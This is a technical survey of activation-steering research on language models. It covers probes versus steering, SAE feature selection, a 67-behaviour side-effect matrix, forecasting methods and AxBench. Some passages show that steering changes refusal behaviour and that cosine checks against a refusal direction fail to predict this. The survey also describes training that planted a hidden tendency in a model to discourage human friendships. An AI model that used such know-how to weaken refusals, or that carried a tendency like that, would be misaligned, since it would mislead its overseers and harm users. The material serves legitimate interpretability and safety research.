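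Of Billa's five families, sequences, arithmetic and geography are the better examples of concepts that can be read but do not respond to steering, because their *A*_mlp had passed 0.5 by layer 11. Word changes first passed 0.5 at layer 19 and peaked at 0.647, while analogies first passed it at layer 20 and peaked at 0.629. The paper's tables therefore contradict, for these two families, Billa's conclusion that the middle layer already encodes all five with *A*_mlp above 0.7 at layer 15.

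Billa also trained an ordinary linear classifier, which was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five families. This may be weak evidence of encoding, because the groups were very unequal in size. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the classifier's task was to separate these from the rest, always guessing "not November" would have been 98% accurate. AUROC or balanced accuracy would have been more informative.

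### Why a readable answer may not respond

According to Billa, steering fails when the steering vector doesn't line up with the output. Write *C*(*h*) for the token scores that the logit lens reads from an activation *h*. If the output step is roughly linear, then

*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*),

so adding the vector *d* raises the probability of "November" only if *C*(*d*) gives "November" a high score. A direction can separate the November prompts from the others perfectly and still give its highest scores to unrelated tokens.

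This account works well for the last few layers, where little computation remains after the edit. It is incomplete for the middle layer because the formula skips all the layers after it. Those layers normally turn the activations into the right answer, so they could in principle carry an edit along too. They may instead retrieve the fact again from earlier words in the prompt and overwrite the edit, or respond only to a pattern that one added direction can't reproduce. Billa found that small random changes generally moved the token scores more, per unit of length, in layers where steering failed than in layers where it worked, so the later layers don't simply ignore changes made at that depth.

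Other edits have worked where the logit lens can't read the answer. In Chanin's runs of the city test, swapping SAE features at layer 12 of the same model usually produced the other city's answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes tasks in which a vector steers a model even though the logit lens can't read the answer from the model's activations. So although adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 failed, a different edit at that layer might succeed.

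The gap between *A*_lin and *A*_mlp also overstates how nonlinear the encoding is. *A*_lin uses one fixed linear map, while *A*_mlp uses a trained correction, so part of the gap may come from the training. A "tuned lens", which learns a linear correction for each layer, raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. Much of that answer was therefore linearly readable, though not by the model's own output step.

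*A*_lin is more convincing as a practical predictor. Billa built 24 families with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia, and tested them in five models. The rank correlation between a family's best *A*_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from families that scored near zero on both measures. Among families with *A*_lin above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

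Billa suggests 0.1 as the level above which steering is likely to work. The pair "positive" and "negative" scored above that level, at 0.131, but steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.019. This result covers only one way of measuring sentiment, since a vector could make a whole paragraph more cheerful without making the word "positive" more likely.

The pair "even" and "odd" had an *A*_lin of 0.265 and a rise of 0.006. Billa notes that the steering direction ranked the target word only 15,198th among about 256,000 tokens. But the vector was also short, with a length of 13.9 compared to 112.5 for Europe and Asia. Its effect relative to the change it caused on unrelated prompts was similar to that of the Europe and Asia vector (3.4 and 3.3). Either poor alignment or a weak edit could explain the small rise, and repeating the test with a longer vector would help decide between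 them.

### Features that detect and features that act

Researchers often choose an SAE feature for steering by looking at the texts that activate it, which favours features that detect a concept over features that affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* scores each feature separately for these two roles. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction.

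The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the experimenter steers strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and takes the best-placed token in the list. The score is the increase in

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for that token. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.822 but an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808 for "hair". At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

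Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The filter also helped when applied only to the later layers, so its benefit doesn't come only from selecting later-layer features.

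This test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens. A better check is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges the text. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE scores when it uses filtered features. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered features, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (a factor of 1.2).

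A low output score doesn't prove that a feature is inactive. One feature's top token was "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. "Lenses" was also in that feature's list of top tokens, but the score will miss a feature's effect if the feature mainly promotes words outside its list or changes something less tied to particular words.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

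Features' interpretability is only weakly related to their steerability, so researchers can't reliably choose features for steering by reading descriptions. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for CLIP, a model that encodes images. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest.

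In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from example texts and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had a judge rate whether the output contained the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

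The team summarised the agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 features active at a time, and −0.22 among those with about 520, which is not statistically different from zero. Every SAE came from one fixed layer around the middle of its model, where *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found low input and output scores, so the relationship may differ in later layers.

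Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. This method selects for any large effect, so it could favour features that disturb the model in unintended ways, although the fluency rating limits this.

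After this selection, tau between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering was −0.069. A correlation with gains doesn't show whether more interpretable SAEs still steer better after selection, so it doesn't support the team's claim that the link disappears among the most effective features. For example, suppose selection doubles the steering score of an interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, but the interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. To test the claim, the team would need to correlate interpretability with the scores after selection.

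### Discovery scores and actual effects

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether the statistics used to find a feature also predict the effect of steering with it. They tested four language models, each with one SAE, on up to eleven tasks, such as naming a country's main language. They measured how far the activations at the last token extend along a feature's direction, then fitted a line relating this measurement to the log-probability of the correct answer. The line's slope, which is the feature's coefficient, predicts how much that log-probability should change when the experimenter steers by one unit.

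The team took the ten features with the largest coefficients for each task and steered with them on new prompts. The coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects, depending on the model. For 21% to 50% of the features, the coefficient had the wrong sign.

One reason a concept can be read but not steered is that activations are correlated. Suppose two activations always have the same value in normal text, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A line fitted to predict the answer's score from the first activation has a slope of 1, because the two rise together, but steering the first alone has no effect. Normal text can't show this because it never changes one activation without the other. The model's response can also be curved, so that a slope fitted across different prompts doesn't match the effect of slightly editing the activations on any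 one prompt.

The figure of two orders of magnitude applies to features the team chose for their extreme coefficients. For features chosen by a different statistical method, the typical ratio was 22 to 36. The estimates are noisy because the team fitted the lines within groups of at most eleven prompts, and in this second set noise alone could explain all the sign disagreements. So the evidence that coefficients are far too large is stronger than the evidence that they often have the wrong sign.

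Gradients predicted the effects much better. A gradient records how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation, and a researcher can compute it for a prompt in one backward pass through the model. The predicted effect is

average over prompts of (edit · gradient).

The gradient's prediction had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and nearly the right size. Such close agreement is expected because these edits changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. With larger edits, of five times a feature's highest activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 39% to 74% of features, depending on the model and the selection method. Mueller and colleagues steered at a similar strength, so a gradient would not have reliably predicted their results.

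### Telling the cases apart

A researcher who wants to know why steering failed can work through five tests.

1. **Read the concept.** Train a linear and a small nonlinear probe at several layers and test them on new inputs. Repeat this with random labels, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recommends because a probe can score well by memorising words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* requires the correct answer to be among the probe's top ten at least 10% of the time, and at least 5 percentage points more often than for the control. This test assumes that the probe is flexible enough and reads the right token.
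2. **Replace the whole activation.** Copy all the activations at the chosen layer and token from an input with a different value of the concept. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably isn't using the concept at that point. This assumes that the second input really produces a different answer.
3. **Check the edit where it happens.** Steer, and see whether the probe's reading at the edited layer changes as intended. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, chooses the size of the edit so that the probe reads approximately the desired value. This assumes that the probe still works on edited activations.
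4. **Measure the target in the output.** Try a range of strengths, up to the point where the output breaks down. This assumes that the output measure can detect the concept, which a single word may fail to do.
5. **Measure other concepts and general ability.** Compare edits at equal target effect, and include random edits of the same length. This assumes that the tests cover the concepts most likely to change.

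| Probe reads it | Replacement changes the answer | Steering changes the target | Steering changes other concepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | | | | Not encoded, as far as these probes can tell |
| Yes | No | No | No | Encoded, but apparently not used at this layer and token |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Encoded but unresponsive to this edit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The edit has missed its target |
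| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encoded but entangled, unless general ability falls too |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Selectively steerable |

The third row calls for a different steering direction at the same layer. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which direction steers best. In a study of errors by medical language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared probe directions with contrastive vectors, which come from comparing examples of different error types. The two classified the errors almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, with about 35% for a random control), although they pointed in different directions. Gradients, output scores or a supervised subspace can suggest other directions to test.

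Choosing the wrong layer or token can make a responsive concept look unresponsive. The wrong layer did this with "London" and "Paris" at layer 13. In three of Guo and colleagues' four models, about a third of the features that one discovery method selected had an estimated effect on the answer. When the team removed these features, a probe at the last token predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of them were active only at earlier tokens.

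A researcher who steers with a feature that only detects "primary" may wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't respond to steering. If the dictionary failed to learn a feature for a concept, the researcher may also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode it. The CLIP dictionary, which was trained on ImageNet images, had no feature for 27% of the concepts in one ImageNet-based list and 45% in another. A probe on the original activations avoids this second error.

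In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much steering strength matters by generating 1.4 million steered texts across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small language models. A judge labelled each text as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range, so an experimenter who tried only a few strengths could miss every strength that works.

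No single multiplier suited every method. In two of the models, vectors from a linear probe needed a multiplier about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors to have a comparable effect, perhaps partly because the vectors had different lengths. Many concepts would look unresponsive if the probe vectors were used with the smaller multiplier. With the larger one, the difference-of-means vectors would damage the text in general, which could be mistaken for entanglement.

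## Sixty-seven behaviours: how steering one changes the others

A study that checks only one or two off-target concepts can easily miss the one that changes most. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore steered about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and measured how steering each one changed the other 66. The behaviours are things an AI assistant might do in an answer, such as giving examples, showing empathy, admitting uncertainty or refusing a request. The experiments used three open language models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which have 4, 12 and 7 billion parameters. The results are presented as a cross-effect matrix, a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour.

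### Building the matrix

1. **Make a steering vector for each behaviour.** The team took the difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts, at one layer near the middle of the model. One prompt in each pair expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it.
2. **Find a usable range of strengths.** For each vector, the team looked for the widest range, from negative to positive, in which every sampled text stayed coherent. The unsteered model's perplexity (how surprising it finds the text) could rise by at most 20%, and a second check ruled out very repetitive text.
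3. **Generate text.** There were six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, the model wrote four texts at each of five evenly spaced strengths. This makes 96 × 20 = 1,920 texts per vector, or about 128,000 per model.
4. **Score every text on all 67 behaviours.** The judge was a larger language model, Gemma-4-31B, which rated most behaviours from 1 to 4. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a text can score 2.3.
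5. **Fit a line for each prompt.** The slope of the line shows how much the score changes per unit of steering strength. The matrix entry is the average slope over all 96 prompts.
6. **Discard vectors that don't work.** A vector had to change its own behaviour in the intended direction on at least one prompt set, and never significantly in the wrong direction. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 vectors passed.

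With α as the steering strength, ᾱ as its average and *s* as the judge's score, the slope for one prompt is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) × *s* / Σ (α − ᾱ)².

Suppose the vector is for humour, the measured behaviour is empathy, and the prompt is a complaint about an app that keeps crashing. The scores below are invented, and each is an average over four texts.

| Steering strength | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
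|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy score | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The numerator is −0.034 and the denominator is 0.004, so the slope is −8.5. The strengths span a range of 0.08, so empathy falls by 8.5 × 0.08 = 0.68 points from the lowest strength to the highest.

Other prompts will give different slopes. Suppose the average over all 96 is −3, with a standard deviation of 10. The side effect of humour on empathy is then −3 × 0.08 = −0.24 points. To test whether this could be chance, the team divides the average slope by its standard error:

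*t* = −3 / (10 / √96) = −2.9.

If steering humour had no effect on empathy, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 0.4% of the time. But Gemma-3-4B's matrix has 3,432 entries to test, and about 170 of them would pass the usual 5% cutoff even if no vector had any side effects. The team therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which lowers the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 5% of the entries that pass are false alarms. When a third of the entries pass, the cutoff is about a third of 5%, or 1.7%, so the humour example would count as significant.

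Averaging can hide effects that occur in only one kind of conversation. If a vector changes a behaviour by 0.6 points on one prompt set and has no effect on the other five, the entry is only 0.10, which is about the smallest effect the team could detect. This matters most for safety behaviours, whose main chance to appear is on the borderline-harmful prompts.

### How common the side effects are

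| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Average number per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strongest tenth, in points | above 0.44 | above 0.78 | above 0.76 |

The typical vector thus changed between a third and half of the behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. Most of these changes were small on a four-point scale, but some were as large as an experimenter might hope to see in the target behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points.

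The number of side effects varied widely. In the same model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The second vector isn't necessarily more selective, because the table doesn't compare side effects with the change in the steered behaviour. Each vector was tested over its own range of strengths, so one with many side effects may have been applied more strongly. Dividing each side effect by the vector's effect on the behaviour it was meant to steer would allow a fairer comparison.

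Steering one behaviour sometimes changed another whose own vector had failed. In Gemma-3-4B, 172 of the significant side effects were on the 15 behaviours without a working vector. A behaviour that doesn't respond to its own difference-of-means vector may therefore respond to a different edit.

As a control, the team steered with random directions, which changed the scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects don't come from noise in the judging. But the control covered only six matrix entries and one random seed. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because they rarely match anything the model uses. Vectors built from randomly paired prompts would be a harder test, since they would point along directions in which the model's activations normally vary.

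### Longer and shorter answers

Many of the side effects follow one pattern. Vectors that make answers more elaborate raise the scores for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lower those for punchiness and minimal answers. Vectors that make answers terse do the reverse. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

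To measure this pattern, the team assigned one number to each steered behaviour and one to each measured behaviour, choosing them so that their products match the matrix as closely as possible. These products account for about 64% of the variance in all three models. The 22 to 33 side effects of a typical vector are therefore far from independent, and many of them reflect the same change in how much the model says.

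The pattern remains after correcting for text length, so it isn't simply the judge giving higher scores to longer texts. The team estimated how much each score depends on length in unsteered text and subtracted that part, after which the pattern accounted for an even larger share of the variance (71% to 76%). Overlap between the judge's scoring instructions doesn't explain it either, because in unsteered text the strongest pattern across the 67 scores accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. Steering evidently makes these behaviours rise and fall together much more than they normally do.

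After the team removed the elaboration pattern, most of the change remained in 43% to 50% of the significant side effects. In the Gemma models, most of the change in safety behaviours remained, but in Qwen2.5-7B these behaviours mostly followed the pattern. A researcher who controlled only for length would therefore miss many of the safety-relevant side effects in Gemma.

### Opposite effects in opposite directions

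Two behaviours can affect each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty made it less thorough. One possible reason is that a thorough answer includes caveats, while a very uncertain answer contains less. In the three models, 39, 95 and 53 pairs showed this kind of reversal, which is 18% to 26% of the pairs in which the behaviours significantly affected each other. A stricter test, which required both effects to be significant in their observed directions, confirmed all 39 pairs in the first model, 89 of 90 in the second (five more had too little data to test) and 46 of 53 in the third.

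Symmetric measures of similarity, such as cosine similarity, cannot predict these reversals because they give the same prediction for both effects in a pair.

With 18% to 26% of pairs reversed, a symmetric measure could still predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly. It gets one of the two signs right in each reversed pair and could get both right in every other pair.

Cosine similarity predicted side effects much less accurately than this limit allows. The team fitted a line to predict side effects from cosines and tested it on behaviours left out of the fit. The line explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. Correcting for activations varying more in some directions than in others raised the first two figures to 22% and 23% but lowered the third, so a researcher would not know which version to use without measuring side effects first. The low figures must have other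 causes besides reversals, such as the way later layers process an edit.

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between vectors does predict side effects. They steered answers about climate change towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one, so a score of 50% means no change in emphasis. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the overlap between the vectors increased the gap in scores between the target value and the other three from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

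The separate scores give less support to their argument. Before the correction, the vectors overlapped heavily, yet the other values scored 49.4% on average, which is almost no change. After it, they averaged 42.9%, so steered answers emphasised them less than unsteered answers did. The target's score rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a new drop in emphasis on the other values, which a perfectly selective edit would not cause.

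### Similarity to the refusal direction

Researchers often use cosine similarity as a safety check. They find a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, then compare it with a new steering vector. A cosine near zero is supposed to mean that the vector won't affect refusals.

If this safety check worked, vectors that point towards refusal would make the model refuse more, so their cosine with the refusal direction would correlate positively with the change in refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. None is statistically different from zero, and the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals are only 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. A weak positive relationship is still possible, but not one strong enough for the check to be useful.

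By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that this cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering affected safety in five of six models, and almost none in the sixth. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. The refusal score in the cross-effect matrix averages over six prompt sets, only one of which consists of borderline requests, so it could miss changes that appear only when a request is clearly harmful.

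Even where the correlation is strong, a low cosine doesn't show that a particular vector is safe. A cosine doesn't account for a vector's length, so a vector with a cosine of 0.05 shifts the refusal reading as far as a vector one tenth as long with a cosine of 0.5. Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that the standard refusal direction isn't necessarily the one most responsible for a vector's damage to safety. A vector perpendicular to every known refusal direction at the edited layer can still affect refusal if later layers transform the edit.

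### Forecasting from unsteered text

A better forecast would account for those later layers. The team tried to do this without steering the model, using 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary texts per model.

For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the edited layer. They also trained a linear map, *W*, to predict the activations at this later layer from those at the edited layer. If *v*ᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour *i* and *r*ⱼ is the probe direction for behaviour *j*, the forecast is

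predicted effect of *i* on *j* = (*W* *v*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ.

*W* estimates what the edit will look like a few layers later, and the probe estimates how that will change the behaviour. A positive result means the behaviour should increase, and a negative result means it should decrease.

An invented example with two activations shows how this can predict a reversal. The steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. The later layers keep the first number and add half of it to the second. The probes for A and B are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

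| Behaviour steered | Steering vector | After later layers | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.1) | −0.5 | +1.1 |

Each vector increases its own behaviour, but steering behaviour A raises behaviour B, while steering B lowers A. The forecast can differ between the two directions because it uses a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one. The forecast also works for behaviours without a working steering vector.

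To test the method, the team predicted all of each vector's side effects and compared the predicted order with the measured order. The first three rows of this table show the rank correlations, and the last two show how often each method predicted the right sign for the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
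| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Correct signs, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct signs, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecast predicts direction better than always guessing the more common sign, which was right 50% to 58% of the time. But where both methods could make a prediction, the forecast beat cosine similarity by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to the matrix as a whole, but its most confident predictions of direction are about as reliable as those of the more complex forecast.

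### What the forecast leaves out

The forecast does little to predict how large a side effect will be. The size depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours change easily whatever the experimenter steers. The measured behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone.

Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change therefore finds large side effects more reliably than the forecast does. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest, 42% to 54% were among the largest tenth of side effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. But the ranking requires first measuring the side effects of other vectors in the same model.

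Missed effects are the more serious problem for an experimenter who wants a warning. The tenth of side effects that the forecast predicted would be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that were actually largest. The forecast did predict the correct direction for 90% to 97% of the effects that were actually largest. To find 62% to 69% of these large effects, the experimenter would have to check half of all the predictions.

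The correlations in the table also cover only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, which were 42, 37 and 46 of the 67. Over all 67, the forecast's correlations were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the team replaced the predicted change in activations with the real change after steering, the correlation rose noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B, from 0.393 to 0.447. But when they retrained the probes on activations from steered runs, the correlation reached 0.65 to 0.70 in the three models. The later activations therefore contained much more information about the side effects than the original probes could use. This fits the earlier finding that the direction that best detects a concept in normal text may not be the one that changes the output. However, retraining the probes requires steered text, so this method can't predict side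 effects before any steering is done.

The method is more useful for comparing whole vectors. The length of *W* *v*ᵢ, the predicted change at the later layer, had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the vector's average side effect. Part of this correlation comes from differences in steering strength, because the team steered more weakly with more disruptive vectors. Adjusting for strength reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero. An experimenter choosing between several vectors for the same purpose could use this length to decide which to test first.

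### Predicting which SAE features steer cleanly

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asks a similar question about SAE features but does not try to predict which behaviours will change. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four language models and measured two properties.

- *Stability* is high if a feature changes the next-token scores in a similar way in every context. It is the average absolute cosine between the change in one context and the average change.
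- *Collateral per effect* is the number of features that change by more than 0.05 in a later layer's SAE, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

Duan then used statistics available before steering to predict both stability and the number of later features that changed. These statistics included how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours, how often it is active together with other features, and how strongly its direction would change the next-token scores if the remaining layers did nothing. For stability, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.55 in GPT-2 small and 0.59 in Pythia-70M, but only 0.03 in Gemma-2-2B. For a signed version of the stability score, which counts opposite effects against a feature, the correlation was 0.40 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the number of later features that changed, it ranged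 from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of these correlations are higher than those for the 67 behaviours, but the tasks are not comparable, because Duan predicts one overall property of a feature while the behaviour forecast ranks dozens of separate side effects.

As a practical test, Duan used the predictions to select features expected to steer cleanly or messily, then steered with them on new text.

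| Model | Stability: clean, messy | Collateral per effect: clean, messy | Statistically clear benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.43, 0.45 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.21, 0.28 | Collateral |

The selection helped in every model, though not always in the same way. It reduced collateral per effect by about a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4% in Gemma-2-2B. Stability scores in both models were so low that even features in the "clean" group had quite different effects from one context to the next.

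The single statistic that best predicted collateral also differed by model. It was crowding among feature directions in GPT-2 small, and the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan concludes that the general method carries over to new models but no particular predictor does. The study covered only four models, each with a different SAE, so it can't show whether the differences come from the models or the SAEs.

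Neither property measures selectivity, because the study never specifies a target concept. Collateral per effect divides by the total change in the output, including unwanted changes. A feature that raises the probability of hundreds of unrelated words could therefore score better on this measure than one that slightly raises the probability of a single word. The test also used weak steering at a single strength, except for a small check in GPT-2 small, where the benefit for collateral shrank when the strength doubled.

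### The judge, the list and the window

One language model gave all the scores in the cross-effect matrix. A second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, re-scored a sample and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But two language models may share biases, and the first judge agreed much less with human ratings. One of the researchers rated 20 texts for each of 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores but starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Only four behaviours reached the rank correlation of 0.70 that the team had set as its standard. The judge agreed very closely with the researcher on empathy and on detecting harmful intent, but the lowest correlation was 0.30.

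Errors in the judging affect the forecasts too, because the team trained the probes on scores from the same judge. If the judge mistakes a confident tone for thoroughness, the probe will learn the same mistake, and its forecast of a change in thoroughness will appear correct even if only the tone changed. Judging is also less reliable for single texts than for averages. Pan and colleagues found only moderate agreement between judges on individual comparisons (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the judges' averages were very similar.

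The percentages also depend on which behaviours are listed. The list includes initiative, thoroughness, giving examples and several other signs of an elaborate answer. A list with fewer of these would probably show a weaker elaboration pattern and fewer side effects per vector. Most of the listed behaviours concern how an assistant answers, and few concern whether the answer is right, so a vector could make a model worse at arithmetic without changing any score.

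A fixed list can also miss side effects that nobody thought to look for. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one by training models on documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the models showed little of either behaviour. But when the team told one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, to explain science in Ducky's style, 45% of its answers to separate test questions discouraged friendships, compared with none for a model not trained on the documents. Activation steering could also bring out this behaviour.

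This shows that a side effect can come entirely from a model's training text, and that testing the unsteered model may not reveal it. Few people would think to include "discourages friendships" in a test of teaching style, so researchers need to read samples of steered text as well as score them.

The three models have at most 12 billion parameters and come from two families. The elaboration pattern appeared in all of them, but the vectors with the most side effects differed between models. A matrix from one model is therefore a poor guide to which vectors to avoid in another, and larger models may behave differently.

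The team chose each range of strengths to keep the text coherent. This makes it easier to distinguish a change in behaviour from a general breakdown, but it also excludes degenerate text from the matrix. The slopes also rely on side effects growing steadily with strength. A straight line was a significantly poor fit for 12% to 23% of the groups of texts tested, compared with the 5% expected by chance, though the curvature was slight. Outside the tested range, a side effect could level off or reverse, so an experimenter who needs stronger steering would need to measure the side effects again at that strength.

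## What steering costs a language model in general ability

The cross-effect matrix mostly covers how an assistant answers, not whether the answer is right. Steering benchmarks partly fill this gap by testing whether a steered model still answers the question, writes fluent text and passes standard exams. They also compare activation steering with asking for the concept in the prompt, which has proved hard to beat.

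### Three ratings for each answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE features. They tested Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each concept, they collected 144 example answers, half of which contained the concept, and used these to build a steering vector or train another method.

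The steered model then answers ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gives each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), for relevance to the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

Overall = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*).

As a rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the overall score falls towards zero. The benchmark therefore sets an answer's overall score to 0 if any of its ratings is zero.

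Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report some rated answers from their own use of this test. When they steered a model with a "China" feature and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge rated this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so the overall score was 0. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gave this answer an overall score of 1.5. An ordinary mean would have put the two answers much closer together, at 1.0 and 1.67.

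Methods need different strengths, so Wu and colleagues chose one for each method and concept. They generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, picked the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. The results therefore show the best compromise found for each method between expressing the concept and preserving the answer.

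| Method | Overall steering score (0 to 2) | AUROC for detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC on the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
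| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

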